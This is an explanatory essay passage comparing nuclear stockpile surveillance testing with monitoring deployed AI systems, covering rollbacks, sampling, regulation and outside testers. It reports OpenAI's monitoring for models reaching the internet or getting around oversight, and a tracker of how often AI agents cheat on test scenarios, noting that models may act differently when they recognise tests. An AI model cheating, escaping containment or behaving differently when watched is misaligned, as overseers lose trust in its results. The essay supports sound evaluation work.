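| Repair | Retrofit each unit | Rewrite the system prompt, or have the provider retrain the model |
| Roll back | Rarely possible | Restore last month's configuration |
| Withdraw | Dismantle or destroy | Switch the assistant off |

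Rolling back a system prompt can take minutes if the operator has kept the old one, whereas weapons engineers have to open every warhead they change. *Lifetime Extension Program (LEP) Executive Summary* (2009), by JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, estimates that adding certain safety features inside every nuclear weapon in the stockpile would take more than a decade. That would be an unusually large project, but even a small retrofit means transporting and dismantling weapons.

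Noticing a fault in an AI system and finding its cause usually takes longer than fixing it, which is largely why the faults in Anthropic's products in 2025 and 2026 lasted between 4 and 34 days.

A rollback can restore the shop's own prompt, but not a model that the provider has withdrawn. It also brings back any faults that the update had fixed. It doesn't help if the failure came from a change in what customers ask, as it did with the bad hinges, and it doesn't recover refunds that the shop has already paid.

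### When a fix creates a new fault

Suppose the assistant receives 100 damage claims a day. It wrongly pays 10 and wrongly refuses 5. To reduce the wrong payments, the shop adds a line to the system prompt that requires a photograph of the damage. Wrong payments fall to 2 a day, but the assistant also refuses honest customers who can't upload a photograph. Wrong refusals rise to 14, so the total number of mistakes rises from 15 to 16 a day.

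If the shop reran only the claims that the assistant had wrongly paid, the fix would look like a success. The shop also needs to test a fresh random sample of damage claims, because the new prompt starts a new lot.

A bad fix to an AI system can reach every customer at once. A retrofit reaches weapons gradually, so engineers can inspect the first refitted units while the rest still have the old part. The shop can get the same protection by giving the new prompt to half of its customers and comparing the two groups. It would need about 165 graded claims from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in wrong refusals from 5% to 14%. At 50 claims a day per group, that would take three or four days.

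If the existing fault is serious, the shop shouldn't leave it in place during those days. It can immediately send damage claims to employees, then test the new prompt on past claims before using it with any customers.

### OpenAI's halt system

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described how the company handles its most capable models during research, use by its own staff and public release. A model has to pass a review before it moves from one stage to the next.

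OpenAI trains models without internet access during research. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway, the job stops automatically. OpenAI can also stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). The 35-second figure does not apply to released products such as ChatGPT.

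EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI strengthened its safeguards after a July incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI concluded that isolated computing environments alone could not contain highly capable models. It now monitors most uses of its models inside and outside the company, including every internal use that involves tools.

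A fast halt limits the damage while investigators look for the cause, much as a suspension does for ammunition. But the 35 seconds start only when somebody orders the halt. The furniture shop handles less than one conversation in that time, so cutting the halt time to five seconds would prevent almost no wrong refunds. Its cumulative sum takes about six days to detect a rise in failures from 1% to 3%, and shortening that by a day could prevent many wrong refunds.

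Restarting safely takes more work than stopping. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes that companies produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good results. Ideally, these documents would be "safety cases", evidence-based arguments of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and says it will be difficult to make the arguments as rigorous for AI as they are in those fields.

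### How weapons testing fell behind

Skipping a test has no visible effect on a warhead, so a testing programme can fall behind for years without any obvious harm. Because a safety study was missing, the W88 missile warhead had only 3 of its 12 planned flight tests between 1992 and 1995, and only 15 of about 28 planned laboratory tests.

Moving the work between sites also caused delays. Pit tests fell four to five years behind after the Rocky Flats plant stopped production in 1989. Los Alamos later caught up on most of them, and the department "wrote off" about ten others, in some cases because it judged that it already had enough data. Some of those judgements may have been sound, but a programme that can cancel overdue tests can make its backlog look smaller than it is.

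The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Stockpile Surveillance Testing* (2001) reported that the W88 had improved to 9 of 12 flights in the four years to September 2000, while the W62, another missile warhead, had fallen to 5 of 8. Los Alamos took over gas valve testing in 1995 without extra money or enough capacity, and didn't start testing for nearly four years. By 2000 it had 61 overdue valve tests, almost three years' work at its fastest rate.

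Sandia's rule was that a weapon type should get at least 75% of its planned tests over four years. Meeting only that minimum still makes defects harder to detect. With nine flights instead of 12, a defect would have to affect about 23% of the warheads, rather than 17.5%, for the tests to have a 90% chance of finding it.

The inspector general and the department also disagreed about ten flights that produced no useful information. The department did not count them as overdue and planned to repeat very few, partly because of the cost and partly because it had data from similar weapons. The inspector general counted them as missed tests, which is more sensible because a flight without data can't reveal a defect. An AI company should likewise not count a sampled conversation as a pass when the log is incomplete or the grader couldn't reach a verdict.

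Five years later, the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Follow-up Audit on Stockpile Surveillance Testing* (2006) found that laboratory tests were behind schedule for seven of the nine weapon types and flight tests for six. W88 flight tests were back on schedule, but the W62 had undergone only 13 of its 36 planned laboratory tests. The department had promised in 2001 to update its safety studies but had finished them for only three types. New safety concerns, poor work by a contractor and a shutdown over the security of computer disks had caused delays.

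### A redesign with fewer tests

In 2007, NNSA redesigned the programme to include fewer laboratory tests of whole weapon systems and more evaluations of individual non-nuclear parts. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Follow-up Audit of the Stockpile Surveillance Program* (2012) credits the redesign with eliminating the earlier backlogs. The backlogs probably disappeared partly because the new plan required fewer laboratory tests.

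It made sense for NNSA to spend more effort on predicting how old parts would fail. Traditional tests were finding fewer and fewer manufacturing defects, according to a 2006 study by NNSA and Sandia cited in GAO's *NNSA Should Evaluate the Role of the Enhanced Surveillance Program* (2016). But NNSA cut those tests before the replacement was ready.

JASON warned in 2009 that "the surveillance program is becoming inadequate", but in the same summary it reported no evidence that ageing and refurbishment had made the deployed warheads riskier to certify. The warning was therefore about how much engineers would know in future rather than about a known fault.

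The laboratory directors also complained about missing data. In fiscal year 2011, NNSA added $58 million to the surveillance budget and raised the number of laboratory tests from 24 to 58. It had been reporting progress on the ageing work by the amount spent, describing a 20-year plan as 62% complete because it had spent about 62% of the projected $1.5 billion.

GAO's 2016 review found that the ageing work had never grown as planned. NNSA had cut the work's annual budget from $87 million in 2007 to about $38 million in 2015, largely because it considered refurbishing weapons and repairing buildings more urgent. By October 2011, Sandia had completed baseline measurements for 63 of 235 non-nuclear components. Officials told GAO that completing the full set of evaluations, once due by 2012, was no longer a goal. The budget for ordinary tests recovered, so the later cuts fell mainly on the work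 meant to give early warning of ageing.

Shane Reese, a statistician at Brigham Young University, and colleagues from Los Alamos estimated that halving the number of inspections would lower confidence in the stockpile's reliability from 95% to 80% within seven years, according to BYU News' *BYU statistician calculates uncertainty of aging U.S. nukes*. The university's summary adds that if inspections stopped altogether, reliability would fall almost to the odds of a coin flip. That wording is misleading, because a warhead does not age faster when nobody inspects it. The fall is better understood as a loss of knowledge about the stockpile.

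The official reliability figures did not show this loss, because missed tests lowered only the officials' confidence in them.

The furniture shop could make the same mistake if its grader went on leave and its weekly report kept showing last month's 1% failure rate. It can avoid this by reporting the numbers of planned and completed tests beside every rate, such as "1% from 1,100 of 1,500 planned conversations in November". The report should leave the rate blank if too few people have graded conversations that month. If the shop decides to grade fewer conversations permanently, it should record who decided this and why. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *The National Nuclear Security Administration's Universal Change Control Process* (2023) covers the formal process NNSA now has for changing its test requirements.

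### European duties after release

The European Union's AI Act has the most direct counterpart to weapons surveillance. It requires the provider of a "high-risk" system, such as software that ranks job applicants, to run post-market monitoring throughout the system's lifetime. The provider must write a plan and actively collect and analyse data on the system's performance. The Act does not set a sample size, confidence level or interval between tests. A company could meet its duty with a well-designed random sample, but it could also propose a plan that relies heavily on customer reports.

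Providers must also report serious incidents, usually within 15 days of learning of them. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

These duties were due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to no later than December 2027 for most standalone systems and August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery. The furniture shop's assistant would probably not count as high-risk in any case.

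Since August 2025, the Act has also required companies with the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, test them adversarially, and track and report serious incidents. These evaluations could catch dangerous abilities that a random sample would miss. But the Act doesn't require companies to regularly estimate a failure rate from production traffic.

### Planned changes to medical devices

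American medical-device rules focus on changes to a device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with the device. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one and what risks each could create. It can then make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan.

For example, the maker of software that looks for signs of a stroke in brain scans might plan to retrain it on scans from new hospitals. The plan could require the new version to detect at least as many strokes as the old one on a separate set of scans. If the new version fails, the maker can't release it under the plan.

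This closely matches the rule that a new configuration starts a new lot. But manufacturers choose whether to submit such a plan, and changes to the software trigger the tests. If a hospital buys a new scanner and the unchanged software starts to miss strokes, the plan may not require a test. The FDA can order additional surveillance of certain devices. Manufacturers must also report deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions, but somebody has to notice that the software was wrong before an incident gets reported.

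### State laws and the White House accord

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies mainly to the largest developers of frontier models. They must publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent risk of death or serious injury. They also send the state regular summaries of how they have assessed catastrophic risks from using models inside the company. None of this requires them to draw a random sample of answers from a released model.

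OpenAI uses one document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, to cover its duties under both SB 53 and the EU AI Act. The framework applies to the company's released models and, in some cases, to models used only internally, where the risk is that a model might get around human oversight.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and to report critical incidents within 72 hours (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). The deadline should bring incidents to the state's attention sooner, but it won't reveal failures that the developer has not found.

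Illinois goes further by requiring annual independent audits of large frontier developers. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state to do so, and the audits begin in 2028, after the law takes effect in 2027. These audits may not test the model. An auditor could confirm that staff followed the company's procedures, or could draw 1,000 conversations at random and have people grade them. Only the grading would provide a new estimate of the failure rate.

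The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed in September 2026, is voluntary. Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later, so the companies may have to choose auditors before knowing exactly which standards will apply.

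The table compares the main duties as of early December 2026.

| Rule | Timing | Main duty after release | Recurring tests on random samples of use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Originally August 2026; later dates proposed | Monitoring plan, performance data and incident reports | Possible, but not specified |
| EU AI Act, most capable general models | Since August 2025 | Evaluations, adversarial tests and incident reports | No |
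| FDA change control plans | In use, optional | Tests of each planned change | No |
| California SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Published framework and incident reports | No |
| New York RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Published framework and incident reports | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Audits from 2028 | Annual independent audit | Only if the audit includes them |
| White House accord | Auditors due by 31 December 2026 | Internal safety team and outside auditor | Only if the audit includes them |

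Congress requires a yearly assessment of the weapons stockpile, but the average sample of 11 weapons per type is Energy Department policy, not law. The law did not prevent the backlogs, but GAO and the inspector general could see how many tests the department had planned and how many it had completed. AI regulators could require companies to publish the same two numbers, even if they let the companies design the tests.

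### Outside testers

Some organisations test AI systems without a legal duty to. OpenAI began a pilot in November 2026 in which four outside organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) assess its models, safeguards and monitoring. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes arrangements for on-site access, disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. Assessors inside the company may be able to examine records that no customer can see, but the pilot depends on OpenAI's continued cooperation.

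An outside group can also test released models without the developer's help. In early December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public website with results from its own safety tests. One measure is how often AI agents cheat on tasks across 25 scenarios.

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
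| Google's Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| xAI's Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The gap between the top three models and the bottom two is too large to be due to chance. It is useful to a company choosing a model because the same outsider, rather than the developers, tested all five.

The smaller gaps are harder to interpret. If Gray Swan ran every scenario equally often, each accounts for 4% of a model's score. Fable 5.2 could therefore have reached 4.1% by cheating every time in one scenario and almost never in the others, or by cheating occasionally in many. Replacing a single scenario might change the order of the top three. More runs of the same 25 scenarios would help little. If the correlation between runs of the same scenario were 0.5, even an unlimited number of runs would give no more information than 50 independent samples.

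The rates also don't measure how often models fail in ordinary use, because the scenarios are not a random sample of what customers ask agents to do. A model that recognises the scenarios as tests may behave differently elsewhere. The furniture shop's assistant has its own prompt, tools and refund rules, which can make cheating easier or harder. If the shop switched to GPT-6.2 Astra because of its 0.8% score, it would still have to grade its own conversations to find out how often the assistant gives a wrong refund.
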